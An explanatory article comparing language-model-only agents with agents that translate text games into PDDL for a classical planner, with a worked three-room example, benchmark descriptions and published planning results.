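# Language-model agents with and without formal planners in text environments

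## What does a text environment ask of an agent, and what does a planner need to know?

A text environment is a simulated world that an agent perceives through written descriptions and changes through written commands. A famous early example is the 1980 game Zork, which starts in a field west of a white house, where the player can type commands such as "open mailbox". Researchers adopted these worlds partly because they leave out physics. Côté, Kádár and colleagues point out in *TextWorld* (2018) that an agent can learn that opening a door gives access to the next room without first learning to turn a knob.

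People who build agents for these worlds now choose between two designs. In a language-model-only agent, a large language model reads each description and picks every command itself. In a planner-backed agent, the language model translates what it reads into a formal problem, and a classical planner, a search program such as Fast Downward, finds a sequence of actions leading from the starting facts to the goal. This translation is called formalization, and it usually produces PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), planning researchers' standard notation since 1998.

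A planner needs a complete description of a problem, but a text environment rarely provides one. Even a house with three rooms shows the difficulty.

### A house with three rooms

The house has a kitchen, a corridor and a pantry. From the kitchen, an open passage leads east to the corridor, and a closed door leads south to the pantry, where there is a coin. The agent starts in the kitchen and must pick up the coin. Its first description reads: "You are in the kitchen. There is a closed door to the south. To the east you see the corridor." The description mentions neither the pantry nor the coin.

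If the agent types "move south", the command fails because the door is closed. A command that fails this way is called an invalid action. If the agent types "open door to south" and then "move south", it reads a description of the pantry with a coin in it, and "take coin" finishes the game. These three commands are enough, but the opening text gives the agent no reason to try them before "move east", which takes two commands, one to go and one to return.

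Côté and colleagues describe games like this one as partially observable Markov decision processes, written (*S*, *T*, *A*, Ω, *O*, *R*, γ). The terms that matter here are these:

- A **state** in *S* is everything true of the world at one moment: where the agent is, whether the door is closed, where the coin lies.
- An **action** is a command, composed from the words in *A*. The function *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the command. In the three-room house that probability is always 0 or 1.
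- An **observation** in Ω is the text that comes back. The function *O* selects it according to the state and the last command.
- The **goal** is a set of facts, such as "the agent holds the coin", and any state that contains them wins. The reward *R* pays out when the agent gets there, and γ discounts rewards that come late.

Partial observability means that the observation leaves out part of the state, so the agent must act to learn the rest. In the example, the opening text would be exactly the same if the coin were in the corridor, so the agent has to go and look for it. The agent also has to remember what it has seen, because each description covers only the current room.

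Many environments make the task easier by listing the valid commands at every turn. *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) calls this a "valid-action handicap" and reports that most strong game-playing agents of the time relied on it. With the list, an agent doesn't have to guess which verbs the game accepts, but it still has to work out which command leads to the coin.

### The same house in PDDL

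A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file sets out the rules by defining the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact that can hold) and the actions. The domain file below is based on the Coin Collector file that Zhang, Jansen and colleagues wrote for *PDDLEGO* (2024), an early planner-backed agent for hidden worlds. The version below adds an action for taking things.

```
(define (domain house)
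  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types room direction item)
  (:predicates
    (at ?r - room)
    (connected ?a - room ?b - room ?d - direction)
    (closed-door ?a - room ?b - room)
    (item-in ?i - item ?r - room)
    (holding ?i - item))
  (:action open-door
    :parameters (?a - room ?b - room ?d - direction)
    :precondition (and (at ?a) (connected ?a ?b ?d)
                       (closed-door ?a ?b))
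    :effect (and (not (closed-door ?a ?b))
                 (not (closed-door ?b ?a))))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?a - room ?b - room ?d - direction)
    :precondition (and (at ?a) (connected ?a ?b ?d)
                       (not (closed-door ?a ?b)))
    :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b)))
  (:action take
    :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?r) (item-in ?i ?r))
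    :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (item-in ?i ?r)))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks that the planner fills with particular objects. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can happen. Its effects are the facts it adds and, under "not", the facts it deletes. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the next state as *s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*) if the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*. All other facts stay the same.

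The problem file states one case: its objects, its starting facts and its goal.

```
(define (problem find-coin)
  (:domain house)
  (:objects kitchen corridor pantry - room
            north south east west - direction
            coin - item)
  (:init
    (at kitchen)
    (connected kitchen corridor east)
    (connected corridor kitchen west)
    (connected kitchen pantry south)
    (connected pantry kitchen north)
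    (closed-door kitchen pantry)
    (closed-door pantry kitchen)
    (item-in coin pantry))
  (:goal (holding coin)))
```

This file contains the whole state, including the line about the coin that the agent in the kitchen could not have written. With that line, the planner can easily find a plan.

### Finding the plan by hand

The simplest method is forward search, which Aiello and Georgievski describe as a short loop. The program starts from the initial facts and checks whether the goal holds. If not, it lists every action whose preconditions hold, applies one, and checks again. Fast Downward also searches forward. It uses a heuristic, an estimate of each state's distance from the goal, to decide which states to try first, as Helmert explains in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011).

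In the kitchen two actions are possible at the start: opening the south door and moving east. Moving south fails its precondition because of the closed door, and taking the coin fails because the agent is not in the pantry. Moving east leads to a corridor whose only exit goes back to the kitchen, so that branch returns to a state already seen. The branch that opens the door reaches the goal in two more actions:

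| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door kitchen pantry south | at kitchen; pantry connected to the south; door closed | both closed-door facts | none |
| move kitchen pantry south | at kitchen; pantry connected to the south; door not closed | at kitchen | at pantry |
| take coin pantry | at pantry; coin in pantry | coin in pantry | holding coin |

The problem has only eight reachable states, so a planner could visit all of them almost instantly. In two the door is closed, in three the door is open and the coin is still in the pantry, and in three the agent has the coin.

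### Hiding the coin

If the planner is given only what the agent has read, the file can't yet name the pantry, so it needs a placeholder, such as "room1", for whatever lies behind the door. Zhang and colleagues instruct their language model to write such placeholders. The file also omits the line that puts the coin in the pantry, because the agent hasn't seen the coin, but the goal stays the same.

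No plan exists for this file. Only the action "take" adds the fact that the agent holds the coin, and it requires the coin to be in a room. No starting fact puts the coin in a room, and no action adds such a fact. A planner that searches all five states still reachable finds the goal in none of them and reports failure.

The cause is the closed-world assumption, under which any fact that the problem file does not list is false. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021) describes this as the usual way of reading PDDL 1.2. The file above never states that the passage to the corridor has no closed door, because omitting the "closed-door" fact is enough. Without this convention, a problem file would have to list everything that is false about the house. But the convention also leaves no way to mark a fact as unknown. If the file omits the coin's location because the agent doesn't know it, the omission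 means that the coin is in no room.

Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, argue that methods built on this assumption fail when an agent sees only part of its environment. This is true of methods that translate once and plan once. But an agent can still plan in stages, with a smaller goal such as entering an unvisited room. The incomplete file contains enough to produce a plan for that goal, which is to open the door and move south.

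### What a planner guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) use these two properties to distinguish planners from language models. Language models guarantee neither property, so the study uses a separate program to check their plans.

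Completeness guarantees an answer only if the search finishes, so a time-out does not show whether a plan exists. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Aiello and Georgievski show how quickly the possibilities grow: with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the action of loading a container already has 45 million possible instances. When Corrêa and colleagues gave classical planners thirty minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each of 360 difficult tasks, the best planner solved 234. A house with a dozen rooms is tiny by comparison, and the search itself is unlikely to be the obstacle there.

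Soundness has a more serious limit in text environments, because it guarantees only that a plan is correct for the files the planner receives. If the language model omits the two "closed-door" lines, the planner treats the door as open under the closed-world assumption and returns a two-step plan to move south and take the coin. The environment rejects the first command because the door is closed. If the model instead records a wrong guess that the coin is in the corridor as a fact, the planner returns an equally sound plan that sends the agent east, where there is no coin.

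Gong and colleagues call a failure a solver error when the planner cannot read the PDDL or cannot find a plan for it, as with the hidden coin. They call it a simulation error when the environment rejects an action that the plan treated as possible, as with the forgotten door. Some mistakes cause neither error, such as a false line about the corridor when the plan goes south. That line can remain in the file unnoticed until the agent needs the corridor.

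The guarantee does help people locate errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a planner-backed agent fails, a person can compare the latest observation with the PDDL and correct the faulty line, whereas a bad choice by a language model leaves no such record. The argument is sound but limited, since it assumes the person can read PDDL. How often language models write faulty PDDL is an empirical question.

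### Five test environments

TextWorld, a framework from Microsoft Research, generates text games of a chosen size and difficulty. It stores each state as a set of logical facts and each action as a rule that removes some facts and adds others, so its games already have the form of planning problems. The agent sees only the sentences that TextWorld builds from those facts.

Coin Collector is a larger version of the three-room example. Yuan, Côté and colleagues introduced it in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) as a chain of rooms with a coin at the far end and, in the harder modes, dead-end rooms along the way. Zhang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both use the later version by Jansen and Côté, which has up to eleven rooms and can have doors between them. Gong and colleagues count a game as won when the coin appears in the text, so the agent doesn't have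 to take it.

Cooking World adds objects to the search. The agent reads a recipe, gathers the ingredients from rooms and containers, cuts and cooks each one as directed, then prepares and eats the meal. Some mistakes lose the game, such as slicing a carrot that the recipe says to chop. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games for testing language models, divides Cooking World into ten difficulty levels, from one location and one ingredient to twelve locations and three ingredients.

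ALFWorld turns household tasks from a visual robot benchmark into text. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) defines six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and sets aside 134 test tasks in rooms that do not appear in training. The agent moves between numbered drawers, shelves and appliances, and must open the closed ones to see inside. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten kinds of command for this. Shridhar and colleagues wrote the game's rules in PDDL and used Fast Downward to track its state, so a correct domain file exists even in experiments where the agent isn't given it.

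Robotouille (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) is a cooking simulator with files modelled on PDDL but with delayed effects added, so that a patty becomes cooked only some steps after it goes on the stove. Its synchronous tasks involve no waiting, but in its asynchronous tasks a good agent cuts the lettuce while the patty cooks. Such overlap falls outside classical planning, which has no explicit representation of time.

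### Measures

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal within a limit on steps, so comparisons need to account for that limit. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stop a run at 1.5 times the shortest possible number of steps. Under that rule, GPT-4o completed 11% of the asynchronous tasks when prompted with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) allows three times the shortest possible number of steps, and reports 31% for ReAct with the newer model Qwen3-235B and 72% to 82% for versions of a graph-based method. The higher ReAct score reflects both a better model and a looser limit, but how much each contributed is unknown. Small samples also make comparisons less certain. Zhang and colleagues test on fifty games per setting,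 where a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Steps are the commands that the agent sends. Researchers often average the number of steps over successful runs only, which can make an agent that solves only the short games look more efficient than it is. Gong and colleagues instead count each executed plan as one step, however many commands it contains, and report the number of actions separately.

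Invalid actions are commands that the environment rejects, and their number depends partly on how strict it is. *TALES* notes that the simulator by Jansen and Côté has a stricter parser than the original TextWorld and does not accept near matches to a valid phrase. ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" both to a command that fails and to one that changes nothing, so a count based on its replies cannot separate the two.

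Model calls and tokens measure how much an agent uses the language model. A call is one request to the model, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. An agent that chooses one command at a time makes at least one call per command. A planner-backed agent can get several commands from a single call, but each repair of a faulty file takes another call. Calls also differ in length. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the language-model-only agent's prompt grew with every command because it included the whole history. The planner-backed agent's prompt started longer because it included PDDL files, but then stayed roughly the same size.

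## How does an agent act with a language model alone?

The simplest language-model-only agent is a short program that passes text and commands between the game and the model. *TALES* tests models in roughly this way. Its prompt instructs the model to reply with one short phrase, such as "get lamp", and recommends the "help" command if the model is stuck. The agent's only information about the current game is in the model's context, the text that the program gives the model before each reply. More elaborate agents differ mainly in what they put in the context and how often they call the model.

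### ReAct in the three-room house

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write a thought before it acts. It enlarges the set of actions from *A*, the game's commands, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the model could write. A thought is added to the context, which the model reads before choosing the next command, but it doesn't change the game or produce an observation. The model can use thoughts to split a goal into parts, record which part is finished, or work out where to look, for instance by noting that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.

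In the three-room house, where the coin lies in the pantry behind the kitchen's south door, a run might go like this:

| | Thought | Command | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no coin here. The corridor is open, so I will look there first. | move east | You are in the corridor. To the west you see the kitchen. |
| 2 | Nothing here. I should go back and try the south door. | move west | You are in the kitchen. There is a closed door to the south. To the east you see the corridor. |
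| 3 | (none) | move south | You can't go that way. The door is closed. |
| 4 | I have to open the door first. | open door to south | The door is open. |
| 5 | (none) | move south | You are in the pantry. There is a coin here. |
| 6 | (none) | take coin | You have the coin. |

The agent needed six commands instead of three. The detour through the corridor was reasonable, but the third command was a clear mistake, because the agent had just read that the door was closed. The environment's reply allowed it to recover. If the model writes each thought and its command in a single response, the run takes six model calls, and the last call includes all the text from the first five rows.

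Yao and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt, in which people had written out runs of similar tasks along with their thoughts. On ALFWorld, the best prompt with thoughts solved 71% of the tasks, against 45% for the best one without them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks rather than to the thoughts, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This objection matters less for newer models, which can play without any examples, as they do in *TALES*.

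### Where the loop breaks down

*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) introduces a household text game that records each kind of error. The agent must deliver three objects to the right places within fifty turns and type "done" at the end. The simulator defines its actions in PDDL, but the agent sees neither those definitions nor a list of valid commands. Of 128 tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini completed 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%, GPT-4o 53% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 28%.

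All fourteen models in the study tried to walk between rooms that don't connect, although the game lists the exits whenever the player enters a room. The better models recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to go straight from the bedroom to the hallway, was told it couldn't, went through the living room instead, and didn't make that kind of mistake again in that game. An invalid action does little harm when the reply explains what went wrong. ALFWorld replies only "Nothing happens", and *TALES* describes the usual result, in which an agent holding one object tries to pick up another and never works out that it can carry only one.

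Stopping too soon does more damage. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to put three objects on a table but never looked in the pantry, where the table was, so it left everything on a side table and typed "done". Jordan and colleagues found that even the larger models tended not to enter new rooms once they had seen something similar to what they were looking for. Written reasoning can make this worse. Llama 3.3 70B had already found the shelf where a book belonged, but put the book on a kitchen counter and then wrote that "on the shelf" might just mean somewhere high.

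Agents also lose track of where they have been, even when their context is long enough to hold the full history. *TextQuests*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tests models on 25 text adventures from Infocom, the publisher of Zork. It gives the model the complete history of up to 500 steps, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. In a post about the benchmark, Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), the researchers describe models that wrongly treated objects they had never touched as already picked up. In the game Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions already in their context. In the three-room house, a similar failure would be an agent in the pantry that can't work out that the kitchen is to the north.

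The agent can then fall into a loop, such as moving back and forth between the kitchen and the corridor. Yao and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, and suspected that the cause was always choosing the most probable next word. *TALES* found loops again in 2025, including weaker agents that kept restarting the game and stronger ones that circled among the same places in Zork. Repeated commands in the history make the model more likely to repeat them again, and Phan and colleagues observed that repetition increases as the history grows.

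### Plans, lessons and maps

Researchers have tried to repair these weaknesses by changing what the model reads and when the agent calls it.

| Design | What the model reads | When the agent calls the model |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | the goal and the whole history | before each command |
| Plan, then repair | the goal, the history and any plan that has failed | at the start, and again when the plan fails |
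| Reflexion | the history of this attempt and lessons from earlier ones | before each command, and after each failed attempt |
| Graph memory | facts that the agent retrieves from a stored graph, with recent text | to update the graph, and to choose a command |
| Lookahead search | the present situation and several possible continuations | many times before each command |

Plan-and-Act and AdaPlanner start with a plan for the whole task. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a version of this design in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. The model writes a complete list of commands, and the agent follows it until the list ends or the game rejects a command. The model then reads what happened and plans again from the current position. The original Plan-and-Act makes more model calls, because one model writes a high-level plan and a second turns each item into actions.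 AdaPlanner writes its plan as a short program with built-in checks and revises it when a check fails.

A plan keeps an agent working toward its goal, but an early plan must rest on guesses when the agent hasn't yet seen much of its environment. In half of their tasks, Jordan and colleagues asked models to list their next commands at every turn. Early in the game, the lists contained entries such as "find apple and table", which the game could not interpret. Later, when o3-mini had seen all the objects it needed, it wrote a correct nine-turn plan that also fixed its earlier mistake of leaving a pillow on the wrong table.

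In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes down what went wrong after a failed run, and the program adds that note to the context for the next try. After a failed run in the house, the note might be "Open the south door before trying to go through it." This method requires a game that the agent can play again and a model that draws the right lesson. The second condition is hard to meet. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and, as of July, found little evidence that they learned from experience. The agents could keep notes between games, and Epoch AI told them that only the final two playthroughs would count, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. The game is of a different kind and the method is looser than Reflexion, but the experiment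 also tests whether written notes improve the next attempt.

A graph memory replaces part of the history with a list of facts. Agents trained by reinforcement learning used such graphs before large language models became dominant in the field; *TALES* cites a 2018 agent that used one to limit its commands to those relevant to the current state. In AriGraph, a 2024 design by Anokhin and colleagues, the language model itself extracts the facts. From the run above, it would store triples such as (pantry, south of, kitchen), and when the door opens it would replace (south door, is, closed) with (south door, is, open). The graph also links each group of facts to the observation they came from. To choose a command, the agent looks up the entries relevant to its goal instead of rereading everything.

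The graph helps the agent keep track of rooms, since it no longer has to find the kitchen's position in a hundred pages of text. But a wrong triple can go unnoticed until the agent relies on it, as can an error in the problem file. The graph resembles a list of starting facts in PDDL, but a classical planner couldn't plan with it because it has no preconditions or effects.

### Moves that look good

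Some bad moves don't produce an error message. Suppose the passage to the corridor has a gate that locks behind anyone who goes through, and a note in the kitchen warns of it. The easiest next command is still "move east", which loses the game.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning leads agents into such traps. They treat it as a greedy policy, which scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the best. They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. When action *a* scores higher than action *b*, one can construct a world in which *a* leads to a dead end worth nothing and *b* leads to a reward of *M*. The policy takes *a* and gets zero, however large *M* is. Beam search, which follows several promising paths at once, fails in the same way because it uses the same scores to decide which paths to drop.

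That result concerns the worst case, and an agent that looks ahead can also fail in a similar world if the reward lies one step beyond its horizon and a small decoy is nearer. The experiments are therefore more informative. Wang and colleagues had language models, by default Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. Some first moves were traps, with a high immediate score but a poor outcome. The greedy agent chose a trap 55.6% of the time and recovered from its first error in only 5.4% of cases. With FLARE, their method for looking ahead, the agent chose a trap 17.8% of the time and recovered in 29.7% of cases. When they forced every method to begin with a correct move, all performed about equally well, so the first move explains most of the gap.

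FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, as does LATS, an earlier agent of the same family. The agent builds a tree of possible continuations, scores them, and passes each score back to the moves that led there. To decide which move *a* to explore next from state *s*, FLARE picks the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* √(log *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)).

Here *Q* is the move's average score, *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the tries of that move, and *c* sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose the agent in the kitchen has simulated four continuations. Three began with "move east" and averaged 0.2, and one began with "open door to south" and scored 0.1. With *c* = 1, the values are about 0.79 for "move east" and 0.93 for "open door to south", so the search tries the door next despite its lower average. By default FLARE searches three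 steps ahead, which is just enough to open the door, enter the pantry and take the coin. The agent then carries out only the first command and searches again.

All this assumes that the agent can find out where a move leads. In a computer game, it can save its position, try a branch and go back. In 2025, Shi and colleagues used a language model to guide Monte Carlo search in text games, and let it draw on memories of earlier failures. Where the agent can't rewind, the model has to predict where each move leads, and the search is only as good as those predictions. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by giving the agent a graph that was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. They also found a gain on ALFWorld, from 61.3% with ReAct to 77.8% with FLARE.

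Equating reasoning with greedy choice also goes too far. A ReAct agent can look ahead in words, for example by writing "the gate will lock behind me, so I should try the door first". Whether it does so depends on the model, and Llama 3.1 8B is weak by the standards of 2026. But FLARE also helped a stronger model, raising GPT-4o's score on one set of questions from 58.2% to 73.6%.

### Scores in games without a rule list

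The case for language models is strongest in games that people wrote for other people, because most of these games' rules have never been written in PDDL. The scores on these games are also the hardest to interpret. On Microsoft's leaderboard for *TALES*, which covers models up to 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on the cooking games generated by TextWorld but only about 16% on Jericho, a set of 54 human-written adventures. *TALES* stops every game after 100 steps, when even a player following a walkthrough would have only 57% of Jericho's points, so the limit explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

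With 500 steps and a measure based on essential puzzles, Phan and colleagues report higher figures:

| Model (2025) | Progress without hints | Progress with official hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |

o3's score is about twice its score on Jericho, but the games, limits and scoring differ. The hints nearly double each model's progress. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in discovering what a puzzle required, which a planner would not have helped with.

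Results also vary widely from game to game. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, Grok 4 earned 86% of the achievements in 9:05, a short game about an office worker's morning, and 15% in Lockout. BALROG, another benchmark for agents, is less relevant here. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, it has only three TextWorld tasks among many grid puzzles and dungeon games, and it describes the valid actions to the model at every step.

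Models may also have read the solutions to famous games. *TALES* reports a strong suspicion of this for Zork, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet named in its reasoning, although the top agents still earned less than half of the available points. The blogger Derek James avoided the problem by writing his own game, with ten rooms, three keys and a chamber that rotates when the player turns a crank in the next room. His agent keeps a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes, as described in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*. Even with these aids, the agent went months without fully solving the game. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* reports that recent models failed to infer how the chamber worked and sometimes got through it by luck. James announced the first complete solution in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026). One win in one small game doesn't establish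 a success rate, but the new model succeeded with memory aids that had already been available.

Newer models have improved far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player must discover. Unlike text adventures, these games don't test vocabulary or reading. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Shortly before that, scores still depended heavily on what the agent remembered. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it had saved, and 99.9% when the surrounding program also preserved its reasoning between calls. The best models could probably now score well above the 2025 results on Jericho and the Infocom games.

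### Why these games suit a language model

A classical planner can use only the actions in its domain file, but a player of Zork gets no such list and has to guess which verbs the game understands. Language models are good at producing suitable verbs because they were trained on a lot of text in which people open, take, light and climb things. The models that Jordan and colleagues tested produced the usual text-adventure commands with hardly any instruction.

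Many puzzles also depend on what words mean. In Zork's dark places, a monster called the grue eats players who have no light. A reader who finds a lamp and then a dark room will connect the two. To connect them in PDDL, someone must write a predicate for light and an action that depends on it, which requires already understanding the puzzle.

The difficulty is even clearer in James's rotating chamber. A domain file would need an action "turn-crank" whose effects specify which passages open and which close. A planner could then find the right number of turns at once, but working out those effects is the puzzle. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. It was formalizing the games, though no classical planner used the rules.

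## Can language models plan when the whole problem is known?

An agent in a text environment has to explore, record what it finds, and work out which actions lead to the goal, all at the same time. Researchers can test the last of these separately by giving a language model everything that a classical planner would get. For the three-room house, the prompt would contain the complete domain and problem files, including the fact that the coin is in the pantry, and the model would have to write all three actions without trying any of them. A program called a validator then applies the actions one by one and checks their preconditions to determine whether the plan works.

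Most of these tests use puzzles from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The most popular is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

### From Codex to the first reasoning models

Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues (2022), in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, tested Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on code, on 18 domains. The prompt contained two solved problems and a new one but no domain file, so the model had to infer the rules. Codex solved 17% of the tasks, or 22% when a program replaced each impossible action with the most similar possible one. It solved no tasks in Blocksworld and did best in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. It solved a Gripper task with 26 balls that needs 77 actions,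 but that plan only repeats one pattern: pick, pick, move, drop, drop.

A year later, GPT-4 did only slightly better. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) explained the rules of Blocksworld to it in English, showed it one solved example, and gave it 600 tasks with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34% of them and averaged about 12% across all the domains in the study. Asking it to write out the state after each action raised its Blocksworld score by only about one percentage point. People did substantially better on the same kind of task.

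The most influential part of the study changed only the names. Scrambling the names in the house domain might turn "move kitchen pantry south" into "xk4 b7 q2 w9". This makes no difference to a planner, because it uses names only to tell symbols apart. In "Mystery Blocksworld", where the names were misleading, GPT-4's score fell from 34% to 4%, and with random names it fell to 2%. Silver and colleagues had already seen Codex drop from 17% to 7% when they replaced the names with random English words, although it still solved nearly all of Gripper. When Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, renamed everything in Blocksworld to labels such as "action1" and "predicate3", GPT-4o solved no tasks.

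These results suggested that the models were adapting plans they had seen in training. The next generation of models showed the same pattern on PlanBench, a benchmark of such tasks from the group that ran the GPT-4 study. Without a solved example, Claude 3 Opus got 59% on ordinary Blocksworld and 0% on the misleading version.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, narrowed the gap. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains, with the names left intact. Fast Downward solved 91, each within ten minutes. The two best models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 59. Both solved every Blocksworld and elevator task. But in Barman, where a robot mixes drinks and has to keep its glasses clean, o1 solved four of 14 and Claude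 one. In Tidybot, where a robot tidies a crowded room, each solved one of 19. The models did best in the familiar domains, so they may still have been relying on memory.

### The LLM-Modulo proposal

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest statement of the sceptical view. Its central claim is that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The paper divides planning into knowing about actions, such as the fact that a door must be open before anyone walks through it, and assembling those actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that language models have plenty of this knowledge, but argue that they retrieve approximate plans instead of assembling correct ones. They attribute much of the apparent success of earlier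 agents to the choice of task. A wedding plan can look good without anyone checking whether it would work, and in a household simulator such as ALFWorld, most mistakes do not prevent success.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a model can't be doing principled reasoning because it spends about the same time on each token however hard the question is. This argument is stronger against a model that answers immediately than against one that first writes thousands of tokens of working and can write more when a problem is harder. They anticipate this objection, but they regard step-by-step working as a change to the original question or to the training.

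Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model generates a plan and external programs called critics test it. In the three-room house, the model might generate a plan to move south and take the coin. A validator would report that the door is closed, the program would add this error to the prompt, and the model would try again. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan. If the critics are sound, any plan they all accept is valid, but the loop finds a plan only if the model eventually generates a valid one.

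Here the language model still proposes the actions, unlike in the planner-backed agents described so far. Kambhampati and colleagues criticise designs that use the model only to translate for a classical planner, because these inherit the planner's limits on what it can express and how fast it can search. Their own design still needs a correct set of rules for the critics. They suggest a language model could draft those rules and people could correct them.

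Some early evidence supported this division of labour. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4's plans improved when a validator pointed out the errors. They also found that LPG, a planner that works by repairing a draft, needed fewer search steps when it started from GPT-4's faulty plans than from an empty or random plan. But when GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results were worse than with no checking, because it rejected some correct answers.

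### Frontier models against three planners

Corrêa and colleagues argue that newer models have overturned the claim that language models can't plan. Their tasks are far harder than PlanBench's. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans that can exceed 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training.

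Each prompt contained the domain and problem files in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools. A plan of any length counted if it passed the validator. The comparison planners were LAMA, which is standard in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Every planner had thirty minutes per task.

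| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
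| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small, and it exists only when the model is compared with one planner at a time. Adding up the best planner score in each domain gives 253, so running all three planners on every task would have solved at least that many. Adding Gemini to the three planners would raise that minimum to 282, because it does well in domains where they do poorly.

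The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats similar actions for each child or tool. The planners did much better than the models in Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, and in Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a wrong push can make the goal unreachable. A search program can return to an earlier state and try another branch, but a model has to detect the mistake in its own reasoning.

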